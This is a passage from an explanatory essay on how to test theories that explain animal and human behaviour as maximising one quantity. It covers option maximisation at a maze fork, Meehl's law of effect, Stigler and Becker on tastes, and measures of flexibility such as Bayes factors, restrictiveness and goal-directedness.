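| Unit | It acted for its colony, which needs the food | An animal without a colony should go right |

The starvation explanation is the most natural of these, and the occupancy principle lets us work out when it applies. Suppose the animal gets four options at every move in the hall but never finds food there. In the dead end, it spends two moves with only one option each, eating and walking out, and then has four options at every move for ever. Let k be the number of moves that its present energy allows. With α at 1 and β at 0, the two branches are worth

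hall: ln 4 × (1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹)

dead end: ln 4 × (γ² + γ³ + …)

With γ at 0.9, the dead end is worth more if the animal has energy for 15 moves or fewer, and the hall is worth more if it has energy for 16 or more. With γ at 0.5, the hall is worth more even if the animal will die after a single move there. A defender who appeals to starvation must therefore assume a fairly long horizon and predict that the animal's preference will change at a particular level of hunger. In the cat and mouse simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the mouse did change with hunger, running from the cat when it had plenty of energy and risking capture to reach the food when it had little.

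A defender of the hypothesis can explain one left turn as a mistake, but not many. If an animal loses concentration on a fifth of trials and turns at random on those, it goes left 10 per cent of the time. The probability of at least ten left turns in 20 trials is then about seven in a million. To explain ten left turns as mistakes, the defender would have to assume a higher error rate, and at a high enough rate the theory would predict nothing.

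Defenders can also combine changes or add another good to the objective, as some psychologists did when they modelled animals as maximising leisure as well as food. Each of these options makes a close fit to the data weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

### The bee that dies by stinging

A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin and tears away part of its abdomen. Stinging is therefore one of the worst things a bee could do if it wanted to keep its options open.

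One reply is that the colony is the agent. A colony may have tens of thousands of workers, so losing one barely affects its abilities, while a bear that eats its honey and larvae could destroy it. On this account, bees should sting readily near the nest and seldom elsewhere. This is roughly what they do, since a bee on a flower rarely stings unless someone handles or treads on it.

Another reply moves from the bee to its genes. Workers seldom have offspring, but they share many genes with the rest of the colony. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for self-sacrifice can spread if

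rb > c

where c is the number of offspring that the altruist loses, b is the number that its relatives gain, and r measures how closely they are related. The rule implies that self-sacrifice should evolve more easily among close relatives, which biologists can check. But genes spread by being copied, and the number of copies is not a number of options. A defender who adopts this explanation has changed the objective as well as the unit, and has saved a different theory.

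The colony explanation cannot be refuted if researchers may choose, for each behaviour, whether a bee maximises its own options or the colony's. If a bee flees from a spider for the sake of its own options and stings a bear for the sake of the colony's, the theory fits whatever a bee does in danger. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance whose options count. Modellers make this decision too, sometimes less visibly. For example, the simulated agent left the fence open for its pet because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had included the pet's location in the agent's own state.

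### Drawn to noise or repelled by it

In the same set of simulations, adjusting two numbers was enough to produce opposite behaviours. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of their four rooms noisy, so that an agent in it jumped to a random neighbouring square whatever action it chose. Agents with a higher β, which gain more from unpredictable events, spent more time there. Agents with a higher γ spent less, because they gave more weight to the future and couldn't reliably reach food from a room where their actions had no effect.

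This was a demonstration of how the principle works, not an attempt to save it from a failed prediction. But if a real rat spends most of its time in such a room, we can say that its β is high, and if it stays out, we can say that its γ is high. One measurement can't determine both numbers, since many pairs of β and γ would give the same share of time in the room.

We could make the explanation testable by estimating β and γ separately. The level of hunger at which the rat starts to prefer the dish would help us estimate γ. With γ known, we could estimate β from the time the rat spends in the noisy room. We would then need to test these estimates on a third task, such as the one in which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' cart moves along a track and its pushes sometimes fail on the right-hand half. With β at 0, the cart spent less time on that half the more often its pushes failed, but with β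 at 1, it spent the most time there at an intermediate failure rate. If the time a rat spends in the noisy room suggests a high β, the rat should also prefer a moderately unreliable place to one that is perfectly reliable or highly unreliable. If it doesn't, adjusting β and γ again would only hide the failure.

### Rats that leave water behind

Experimenters face the same choices with real animals. In *A rodent paradigm for studying perceptual decisions under asymmetric reward*, Zhu and Erlich (2021) trained seven thirsty rats to judge whether a tone was above or below 8 kHz. A rat answered by poking its nose into a port on the left or right, and received water only if it was correct. On about half the trials, lights flashed on one side to signal that a correct answer there would earn 5 to 25 times the usual amount of water, depending on the rat.

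A rat that maximised water would sometimes choose the less likely answer. Suppose it is 75 per cent sure that the tone was high, but a correct "high" earns one drop and a correct "low" earns eight. Answering "high" earns 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 drops on average, and answering "low" earns 0.25 × 8 = 2.

The rats responded to the lights, but not enough. On average they earned 83.2 per cent of what an ideal chooser with equally good hearing would have earned. This result refutes the claim that these rats maximised water, if the claim is taken literally.

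Zhu and Erlich's model accounted for the shortfall in two ways. The first was risk aversion. They assumed that a rat values an amount of water V at V^ρ, and the typical fitted value of ρ was 0.30, which makes eight drops worth only 8^0.3, or about 1.9 times as much as one drop. In the example, "low" is then worth 0.25 × 1.9 ≈ 0.47 and "high" is worth 0.75, so a rat that answers "high" is maximising value even though it gets less water on average. The second was to allow for lapses, by treating the rat's choices as a mixture of weighing the options and two habits, always answering "high" and always answering "low". For four of the seven rats, the habits had about half the weight in the fitted model.

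Zhu and Erlich give some independent support for the risk aversion by citing separate experiments on risky choice, in which most rats also had values of ρ below 1. But they note that the rats may instead have been overconfident about what they had heard. A defender of the hypothesis can therefore attribute the lost water to either the rats' tastes or their beliefs.

Even with these additions, the model failed. It predicts that the flashing lights will matter more when the tone is hard to judge, but in some rats the lights changed the answers by a fixed amount whatever the tone. Zhu and Erlich concluded that the rats were not combining the two cues optimally, but added that this might reflect incomplete learning. They had kept adjusting the difficulty and the rewards during training, so the rats may have been exploring in case the rules changed again. This suggestion is reasonable because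 the adjustments did happen and would have given a rat some reason to explore. It also predicts that if the settings stay the same for long enough, the lapses should become rarer and the rats should earn more.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each assumed that an undiscovered planet was pulling it off course, and calculated where that planet had to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

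Popper worried about rescues because they can protect any theory from refutation. *Neoclassical Economics' Immunisation Strategies Against Behavioural Economics* (Ostapiuk, 2024) describes how Popper came to accept some of them, with Neptune as his example. Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if it was introduced to explain a particular difficulty and couldn't be tested independently. Neptune was also proposed to explain a difficulty, the path of Uranus, but anyone with a good telescope could check whether the planet was there without knowing anything about that path.

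Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. In 1859 he proposed that one or more unknown bodies circled the sun inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, often during eclipses. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the discrepancy, about 43 arcseconds a century, without an extra planet.

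Proposing the planet Vulcan was as legitimate as proposing Neptune, because in both cases astronomers knew where to look. They found Neptune but not Vulcan. If Vulcan's supporters had then replied that it was invisible, their proposal would have become ad hoc. We therefore have reason to take a rescue seriously if it can be tested, and to believe it if it passes.

Suppose we explain the animal's choice of the dead end at the fork by saying that it was starving. We can test this by feeding the animal and letting it choose again. If it now avoids the dead end, the explanation gains support, as the proposal of Neptune did when the planet was found, but if it still chooses the dead end, the explanation fails, as the proposal of Vulcan did. Saying instead that the dead end must have offered options we can't see is like proposing an invisible planet, because no observation could count against it.

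Popper also counted changing a definition as a way to evade refutation. As Ostapiuk explains, we could keep the claim "every raven is black" after seeing a white raven by refusing to call the bird a raven. Klyubin and colleagues' exemption for overwhelming drives allows a similar evasion, if we call hunger overwhelming only because the animal went left.

### Must a reinforcer work everywhere?

Psychologists argued for a long time about Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which seemed to be true by definition. The law holds, roughly, that animals learn to repeat actions that have satisfying consequences. Later psychologists called such consequences reinforcers, and many defined a reinforcer as anything that strengthens the action it follows. Critics complained that this definition reduced the law to the claim that an animal learns because it learns.

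In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), the psychologist Paul Meehl answered them with a story about a Martian who has never felt a need and doesn't know what a reward is. The Martian watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. Turning right brings the rat closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also twists the rat's body to the right and takes it to a box of knotted wood, where the rat finds a cup of sunflower seeds.

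The Martian changes these things one at a time and discovers that only the seeds matter. So far, it has learned only that seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. It then gives seeds to rats for pressing levers, pulling chains, rolling marbles and gnawing through paper, and finds that the seeds strengthen all these actions too.

Meehl proposed identifying a reinforcer by its effect on one action and then predicting its effect on others. His Weak Law of Effect states that anything that reinforces one action will reinforce every action the animal can learn. The law would be false if seeds strengthened rats' right turns but not their lever pressing, even though the rats could learn to press levers in some other way. This would be so whatever we had decided to call a reinforcer.

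A defender might reply that lever pressing wasn't learnable after all. Meehl guarded against this by counting an action as learnable if any experience can strengthen it, so we can settle the question without mentioning seeds. He allowed an exception for actions that compete with a very strong response. For example, a starving cat is unlikely to learn to fetch fresh liver and drop it in a box for a food reward, because its urge to eat the liver is too strong.

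The Strong Law of Effect states that animals never learn without a reinforcer of this general kind. If a rat seems to learn without one, a defender may say that something in the maze was a secondary reinforcer, which gained its power through earlier association with food. Meehl accepted this as long as the defender could identify that thing and show that the rat had met it together with food. He was even willing to consider that turning right reinforces itself. One could test this by blocking the sensations that a right turn produces, or by producing them artificially each time the rat lifts a paw and seeing whether it lifts the paw more often.

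Meehl was less confident about refuting the Strong Law. In a type of experiment associated with the psychologist Hugh Blodgett, rats ran through a maze without food and improved little. When food appeared, their errors dropped sharply, which suggested that they had already learned the maze without a reinforcer. Meehl pointed out that the drop still followed a reinforcer, so the result did not refute the law. He admitted that an experiment that could refute it would be difficult to design until somebody specified amounts and times.

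Meehl's requirement also applies to option maximisation. If access to a hall with four exits makes a rat turn right, it should also make the rat press a lever that opens a door to the hall. If we infer from one maze that the rat looks five moves ahead, we have to assume the same in the next maze. An explanation in terms of options is circular only if we infer the options and the horizon again from every choice.

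### Fixed tastes and changing prices

Economists can explain any change in behaviour by saying that people's tastes have changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed ruling out this explanation by treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone. An economist who sees a change in behaviour must then look for a change in prices or incomes.

Some behaviour seems to contradict this. People who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it, as if their taste for it had grown. Stigler and Becker replied that people don't want hours of listening for their own sake. They want music appreciation, which they produce from time and skill, and the skill grows with practice. The cost of one more unit of appreciation, which Stigler and Becker call its shadow price, is

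π = w/MP − A

where w is the hourly wage that the listener gives up, MP is the appreciation gained from an extra hour, and A is the value of the time that today's practice will save later. Leaving A aside, suppose the wage is $20 and a beginner gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of music. A unit costs the beginner $20. An experienced listener who gets four units from an hour pays only $5 for each, and therefore consumes more of them, although both have the same tastes.

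Heroin works the other way round. Users want euphoria, and past use makes it harder to produce. Suppose someone wants ten units of euphoria and each dose provides one. Later, each dose provides only half a unit, so each unit takes two doses. If the user cuts back only to eight units in response, the number of doses rises from 10 to 16. The user takes more heroin but gets less euphoria, again with no change in tastes.

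This is an explanation after the fact, and it depends on a stock of skill or "euphoric capital" that nobody can see. If we infer from someone's increased heroin use that the stock has fallen, and then use the fall to explain the increased use, our reasoning is circular in the way that worried Thorndike's critics. We can avoid the circle as Meehl did, by finding evidence that doesn't depend on the behaviour we want to explain. For example, we can measure how strongly a standard dose affects a user, or test how well a listener recognises pieces of music.

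Stigler and Becker defended their account on the grounds that explanations based on tastes have "endless degrees of freedom", while prices and incomes have to obey economic laws, such as the law that people buy less of something when its price rises. Their account also predicts that use of a harmful drug can grow with exposure only if demand for euphoria responds weakly to its price, so a tax should have little effect on addicts. By contrast, use of something like music grows with exposure only if demand responds strongly, so a tax should have a large effect. They added that economists can use price changes to estimate these responses separately. The account would therefore be wrong if people took more and more of a drug that gave them less and less pleasure, but largely gave it up when its price rose.

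### Is Becker's programme degenerating?

Popper's test applies to one rescue at a time, but the philosopher Imre Lakatos preferred to judge a whole series. He described science as a competition between research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if these changes lead to the discovery of new facts, and degenerating if they only accommodate facts that have already contradicted its predictions. By this standard, the prediction of Neptune was a success for Newton's programme and the prediction of Vulcan was a failure, though one failure is not enough to make the programme a degenerating one.

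Ostapiuk (2025), in *The Unchanging Soul of Neoclassical Economics*, applied this scheme to Becker's work and judged it a degenerating programme. He took its hard core to be that people maximise utility, that they choose effective means to whatever ends they have, and that markets tend towards equilibrium. Two kinds of change protect this core. One is to let utility include anything, so that a man who gives a kidney to a stranger has maximised his utility. The other is to add limits of time, memory and information, so that a bad choice may be the best one a person could make. Suppose a student picks a badly paid career when a better-paid one was available. We can say she didn't know about the wages, or that she cares about things other than money. If a whole generation does the same and graduates can't find work, we can say the market hasn't reached equilibrium yet.

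The economist Mark Blaug called this habit "adhockery". According to Ostapiuk, Blaug thought that Becker's theory was often so general as to be "compatible with almost any finding", and that its predictions tended to restate familiar observations in elaborate mathematics.

One point in Becker's favour is that many philosophers of economics, as Ostapiuk acknowledges, have given up on Lakatos's scheme, because they can't agree on what belongs to the hard core of any economic programme and because economists can rarely run the decisive experiments that would reveal new facts. Becker also put stable preferences at the heart of his approach, along with maximisation and equilibrium. Ostapiuk leaves stable preferences out of the core and treats them as a rule that Becker adopted to keep his theory from becoming a tautology. If we follow Becker's list, the core rules out a good deal, and the charge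 of tautology is much weaker.

Popper also offers some unexpected support. He thought social scientists should explain actions by assuming that people act appropriately to their situation. He knew this assumption was false, and gave the example of a flustered driver looking for a parking space where there was none. He still recommended blaming the description of the situation whenever a prediction failed, because replacing the assumption would make model-building arbitrary. Becker could defend maximisation in the same way. But Popper later said that people act appropriately to the situation as they see it, and Ostapiuk (2024) objects that this can't be refuted, since we can always attribute to the driver some belief that makes the search sensible. Blaming the description works only if we can find out what the driver believed without inferring it from the driver's behaviour.

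Stigler and Becker's predictions are a better defence, though they vary in quality. They predicted that a lasting change in the environment would affect the young more than the old, who have fewer years left to benefit from new skills. They also predicted more fashion in furniture than in housing, and more interest in fashion in rich countries than in poor ones. Most readers in 1977 would have believed all of this already, so Blaug's complaint seems fair. It is less fair to the prediction about taxes. Everyone expected heroin addicts to respond weakly to prices, but few would have guessed that devoted music listeners should respond strongly. That is the kind of risky prediction Lakatos wanted, and evidence for it would support the programme.

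Becker's later work on addiction is harder to defend. In 1977 he and Stigler argued that stable preferences, applied consistently, leave no room for valuing the present above the future, and that this supposed preference had not helped explain any significant behaviour. In 1988, according to Ostapiuk, Becker and Kevin Murphy explained addiction with a model that allowed people to discount the future heavily. Critics had pointed to addicts who ruin their lives for a short pleasure, but under this model such people can still be maximising. Becker and Murphy also set aside the regrets of smokers who say they want to stop, on the grounds that only actions count.

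Heavy discounting could still be a legitimate addition. Someone who cares little about next year when buying heroin should also save little, skip the dentist and choose a small payment today over a large one next year. If one discount rate fits all these choices, Becker and Murphy have learned something about addicts, but if heroin needs its own rate, that rate only restates the craving in other terms.

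## How can one measure how much a one-quantity theory rules out?

Giving heroin its own discount rate would help Becker and Murphy's model fit addicts, but it would also let the model fit many things that addicts don't do. Any number a theorist can adjust after seeing the data has both effects. Roberts and Pashler (2000) therefore argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that it is a mistake to trust a theory with adjustable numbers just because it fits closely. A reader also needs to know what the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those things out, and how likely other results were.

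At the fork, under the settings used earlier, the maximum occupancy principle predicts a right turn with probability 4^γ/(1 + 4^γ), which rises from 50 per cent when γ is 0 to nearly 80 per cent as γ approaches 1. If we may adjust γ, the principle can fit an animal that goes right on 70 per cent of trials, but not one that goes right on 95 or 20 per cent. But seven right turns in ten trials are compatible with a long-run share anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, so the data hardly exclude the animals that the principle can't fit. The test is also weak if nearly all animals go right between 50 and 80 per cent of the time for some other reason, because the principle was then unlikely to fail.

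### Evidence at the fork

A Bayes factor puts a number on the evidence. It is the probability of the data according to one theory, divided by their probability according to another. Suppose a fixed theory gives a right turn a probability of 0.9 on every trial. A flexible theory can explain either turn equally well, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. If the trials are independent and the animal goes right on eight out of ten, the Bayes factor is

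0.9⁸ × 0.1² / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 4.4

in favour of the fixed theory. If the animal goes right on only five, it is

0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1/165

or 165 to 1 in favour of the flexible theory. The fixed theory concentrates its probability on histories with many right turns, so it gains when they occur and loses heavily when they don't. The flexible theory gives each of the 1,024 possible histories the same probability, and can win only when its rival does badly.

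A Bayes factor measures how much the evidence should change the relative probability of two theories, so the conclusion also depends on how probable each seemed beforehand. Someone who initially thought the flexible theory ten times as probable as the fixed one would still think it about 2.3 times as probable after eight right turns.

Real flexible theories usually contain an adjustable number. Suppose a theory says only that the animal goes right with some constant probability p. After eight right turns in ten, the best value of p is 0.8, and with that value the data are about 1.6 times as probable as under the fixed theory. But we chose 0.8 after seeing the data. If we instead treat every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average over them, the data are 2.1 times as probable under the fixed theory as under the flexible one. Statisticians call this built-in penalty for flexibility the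 Occam factor.

The size of the penalty depends on which values the theory allowed. If its supporters had said that p lies between 0.5 and 1, the advantage of the fixed theory would shrink from 2.1 to 1.1. They would have to state this range before the trials, since anyone can narrow it to values around 0.8 afterwards.

### Why adjustable numbers harm prediction

*How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994), by the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, gives a different reason to distrust flexible theories. Any set of data reflects both a lasting pattern and accidents that won't recur. When we adjust a theory to fit the data, we also fit some of the accidents, which makes its predictions of new data worse. The more numbers we can adjust, the more accidents we fit. The function that rewarded only the alternating animal's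 exact history is the extreme case.

Forster and Sober relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a fitted theory will predict new data of the same kind. Under certain conditions, the estimate is

ln L − k

where L is the probability of the old data under the best-fitting settings and k is the number of adjustable settings. After eight right turns in ten, the theory with an adjustable p scores −5.0 − 1 = −6.0. The fixed theory has nothing to adjust and scores −5.4, so we should expect it to predict better even though it fits worse. (Ten trials are too few for the estimate to be accurate, but they show how it works.)

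More data can reverse the ranking. After 80 right turns in 100, the adjustable theory scores −51.0 and the fixed theory −54.5. The adjustable theory's advantage in fit has grown tenfold, while its penalty is still 1. So the objection applies only to adjustable numbers that improve the fit by less than the penalty.

### Does it matter which came first?

Suppose one theorist says before the ten trials that the animal goes right with a probability of 0.9, and another says the same afterwards. The Bayes factor is 4.4 for both, because the formula has no term for when the claim was made. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill rejected William Whewell's view that successful predictions deserve extra credit.

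In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Sober defended a compromise. A theorist who accommodates known results may have fitted her theory to their accidental features, and we often can't tell whether she has. A theorist who predicted the results can't have done this. Successful prediction is therefore a sign that a theory isn't overfitted, but it has no special value as evidence beyond that. If the theorist who accommodated the results can show how she arrived at her theory, and that she in fact penalised it properly for each adjustment, it may deserve as much trust as the theory that predicted them.

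If an animal at the fork chooses left or right at random, with equal probability, it has about a 5.5 per cent chance of going right at least eight times in ten, and about an 11 per cent chance of going at least eight times to the same side, whichever that is. A theorist who decides after the trials which branch had more options is therefore twice as likely to mistake this animal for an option maximiser as one who decides beforehand. The risk would be higher still if the first theorist could also choose among several horizons and several ways of counting exits, and a reader who sees only the final version of the theory can't calculate that risk.

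### Fitting a theory to random data

Methods such as Akaike's tend to favour more flexible theories as the data accumulate. To measure how much a theory rules out regardless of the amount of data, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, fitted theories to behaviour that a computer generated at random. If a theory fits nearly all of this random behaviour, its good fit to real behaviour is unimpressive.

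A simpler measure would be the share of possible results that a theory can fit exactly, which Selten's index subtracts from the pass rate. Psychologists have tried a similar measure, which Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) rejected in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*. One difficulty is that near misses count as failures. We can adapt an example from the version of Fudenberg and colleagues' paper published in 2026 to two forks. One theory predicts that the animal goes right more often at the second fork than at the first. Another divides all pairs of percentages into a grid like a chessboard and allows only the black squares. Each theory fits half of all pairs exactly, but every pair is close to a black square, so the chessboard theory rules out almost nothing of interest.

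Their measure, restrictiveness, therefore uses the size of the misses:

restrictiveness = average error of the theory on random data / average error of a baseline on the same data

The theorist may adjust the theory to fit each random data set as closely as possible. The baseline is a crude rule with nothing to adjust. A theory scores 0 if it can fit anything and 1 if it fits random data no better than the baseline. The theory about the two forks scores about 0.30 and the chessboard theory about 0.02.

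Restrictiveness says nothing about whether the theory is true, so they pair it with a measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline's error − theory's error) / (baseline's error − smallest possible error)

The errors here are measured on real data. A completeness of 1 means the theory predicts as well as possible from the same information, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline.

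We can calculate restrictiveness and completeness for the occupancy principle at a single fork, with γ adjustable, squared errors, and a coin toss as the baseline. The principle can match any share of right turns from 50 to 80 per cent. If the random shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, its restrictiveness is about 0.53. For a real animal that goes right 90 per cent of the time, the nearest share the principle can match is 80 per cent, so its completeness is 1 − 0.1²/0.4² ≈ 0.94. For an animal that goes right 20 per cent of the time, the nearest share is 50 per cent, the same as the coin toss, so the principle's completeness is 0. A theory that allows any share would have a completeness of 1 for both animals and a restrictiveness of 0.

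### An application to gambles

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measures to an experiment in which people stated how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of each of 25 gambles. The average answer for a 95 per cent chance of 20 Swiss francs, for example, was 15.16 francs. They tested cumulative prospect theory, in which people maximise one quantity, the value of the prizes weighted by distorted probabilities. One adjustable number controls how the value of money levels off, and two control the distortion. Without the distortion, the theory reduces to expected utility. The baseline prediction was each gamble's average payout.

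The random data had to meet two conditions. Each answer had to lie between the two prizes, and nobody could value a clearly better gamble less than a worse one. The 2020 draft reports these results:

| Theory | Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory with the value of money proportional to the amount | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
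| Expected utility | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Prospect theory predicts real people's choices almost as well as possible, but it also fits the choices of made-up people quite well. Dropping the number that controls the value of money barely worsens its predictions and makes the theory much more restrictive, which suggests that this number mostly adds flexibility. Expected utility rules out a great deal, including much of what people actually do.

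Restrictiveness depends on how one generates the random data. When Fudenberg and colleagues varied the distribution slightly, prospect theory's score ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. On gambles with three possible prizes, the score was 0.50. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*, also found that theories look more restrictive over a continuous range of situations than over a finite set. So one can state how restrictive option maximisation is only for particular mazes and a particular range of imaginable behaviour.

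The completeness scores in the table also come from theories whose parameters were fitted to people in the same experiment. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) tested how well prospect theory predicts when its parameters come from earlier research instead. Measured against a cruder baseline, the midpoint between the two prizes, the theory's completeness on the 25 gambles was 0.972 after fitting. When Einsiedler drew the parameters at random from the range that earlier studies made plausible, completeness averaged 0.641. When she drew them evenly from everything the theory allowed, it averaged −0.495, which is worse than guessing the midpoint. About a third of the theory's success therefore came from fitting, and most of the rest came from what economists had already learned about the parameters, with very little from the formula alone.

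### How well does an objective predict a policy?

These measures apply to whole theories. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) designed a measure for a single agent and a proposed objective. It scores how much better we can predict the agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues the objective, with some degree of competence, than by assuming that it acts at random.

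For a single decision, they predict that an agent with utility function U takes action a in situation s with a probability

π_β(a|s) proportional to exp(β × U(s, a))

where U(s, a) is the expected utility of the action. The number β stands for competence. At 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. Of all the policies that achieve a given average utility, this is the most random one, so it assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. The score is

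the maximum over β of the average of [ln π_β(a|s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the agent really does. For a series of decisions, one adds up the scores and lets U include the effects of later choices.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best β makes the predicted probability 0.8 too, so the score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

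MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and it is closely related to the Bayes factor. If the mouse goes to the cheese in eight trials out of ten, the total score is 1.93, so the data are e^1.93 ≈ 6.9 times as probable under the best-fitting β as under a coin toss. This ratio overstates the support for the cheese hypothesis, because we chose β after seeing the trials.

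On this measure, every policy scores 0 for a reward that is always zero, because assuming that an agent pursues it gives us no reason to expect one action more than another. The same is true of any objective that the agent can't affect. Easy goals also tend to produce low scores. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was a strip of three, because more policies do well when the target is larger.

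If U may depend directly on the agent's own actions, a theorist can write the policy into the objective, and every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, as with Shah's function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting U depend only on chosen variables, such as the position of the mouse. But an agent may then score low only because the chosen variables leave out the thing it was pursuing.

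A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and suggest that those who disagree give such scores a minus sign. A test of the claim that animals maximise food, or options, should include the minus sign, because otherwise an animal that reliably chose dead ends would count as evidence for option maximisation.

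### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can be objective. Some of its objections concern odd cases in which the optimal policy and a random one look the same. If there is no cheese in the grid, moving at random is as good as any other policy for getting cheese. If a stone replaces the mouse, the stone can behave in only one way. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

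MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 in the first two cases, and in the third as well if U depends only on where the mouse ends up. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. But if the score measures evidence, 0 is correct, because we can't learn whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it in a grid without any.

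Their objection about how finely we describe a goal is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or relief from hunger, and all four objectives predict the same walk across the grid. We can separate them by swapping the cheese for a yellow sponge or feeding the mouse first, but someone can always propose a finer distinction. The measure can therefore compare the objectives people have proposed, but a high score doesn't show that an objective is the right one.

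Other agents also make the best move harder to calculate. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that left may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the best move for the one watching depends on which. Each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Most animals live among others, so a hypothesis about all behaviour has to cover such cases.

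Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a model fits a system. We can accept this without concluding that all models are equally good. Suppose we use the first ten trials to set β, so that the predicted probability of going to the cheese is 0.8, and then keep β fixed. If the mouse goes to the cheese in only five of the next ten trials, those results are 9.3 times as probable under a coin toss as under the cheese hypothesis. That ratio depends on our model of the mouse, but we couldn't have chosen its value.

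### What a fair test must fix in advance

To test the occupancy principle on real animals, a researcher would first have to write down the horizon, the list of actions and the quantity itself, including the weight β it gives to unpredictable events. As the earlier examples showed, changing any of these afterwards can reverse or remove a prediction. The researcher could estimate the horizon from one set of trials, as long as they kept it the same for the next.

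Researchers would need to compare the theory with rivals that also make definite predictions. Any theory that roughly matches an animal's habits can easily predict better than a coin toss, so one rival should predict that the animal will follow its habits. Researchers would also need to hold back some situations in which the theories make different predictions, and to make those predictions before testing the animal there.

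Suppose an animal turns right in two thirds of its trials at the original fork. With the other settings as before, this implies that γ is 0.5. Now replace the hall with one that has 16 exits. The occupancy principle predicts that the animal will turn right 80 per cent of the time, because 16^0.5/(1 + 16^0.5) = 0.8. If the animal merely has a habit of turning right in two thirds of trials, that proportion should stay the same. After 100 trials, 80 right turns would favour the principle by about 79 to 1, and 67 would favour the habit hypothesis by about 104 to 1. If the animal turned right only 30 times, the Bayes factor would overwhelmingly favour the habit hypothesis, even though its prediction was also poor. The experimenters should therefore also say beforehand how large an error would count against a theory, regardless of how well its rivals predict the result.

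Held-out situations can be much harder than the original ones. In Einsiedler's study, the same people also valued 25 gambles in which they could only lose money. Prospect theory reached a completeness of 0.980 on these when she fitted it to them, but averaged −0.293 with numbers drawn from earlier research on losses. Over gains and losses together, it did worse than the simple rule that a gamble is worth its average payout. A supporter of prospect theory could respond by limiting it to gains, which would make it a narrower theory with a better record, but supporters of a hypothesis about all behaviour can't limit it in this way without giving it up.

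## What happened when other one-quantity theories were put to the test?

Researchers have tested several older one-quantity theories against rivals that made different predictions. Psychologists tested whether pigeons maximise food and whether people help others only for their own benefit. Neuroscientists tested whether activity in certain brain areas tracks a single quantity called reward. Each time, a specific version of the theory failed, but the general claim survived because its defenders could change its meaning or where it applied.

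### Maximising and matching

In a simple example, a person presses one of two buttons on each trial. Button A pays out on 3 per cent of presses. On every trial, whichever button the person presses, button B has a 2 per cent chance of loading a reward, which then waits for the next press of B. *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function* (Prelec, 1982) compares three rules that a sensible person might follow.

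| Rule | Behaviour | Rewards per 100 presses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | Press A twelve times, then B once, and repeat | 4.55 |
| Press whichever button is likelier to pay now | Alternate between A and B | 3.48 |
| Make both buttons pay equally often per press | Several patterns are possible | 3.00 |

Following the last rule, called matching, earns no more rewards than pressing A every time and ignoring B. Under the first rule, a press of B is rewarded nearly eight times as often as a press of A, but pressing B more often gives the next reward less time to load.

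Button A is a variable-ratio schedule, which pays after an unpredictable number of responses. Button B is essentially a variable-interval schedule, which makes a reward available after an unpredictable time and holds it until the next response. In 1961, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein gave hungry pigeons two keys with variable-interval schedules and found that

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the rates of pecking at the two keys and R₁ and R₂ are the rates of food from them. A bird that got two thirds of its food from the left key made about two thirds of its pecks there. This is the matching law, and it implies that a peck earns the same amount of food on average at either key.

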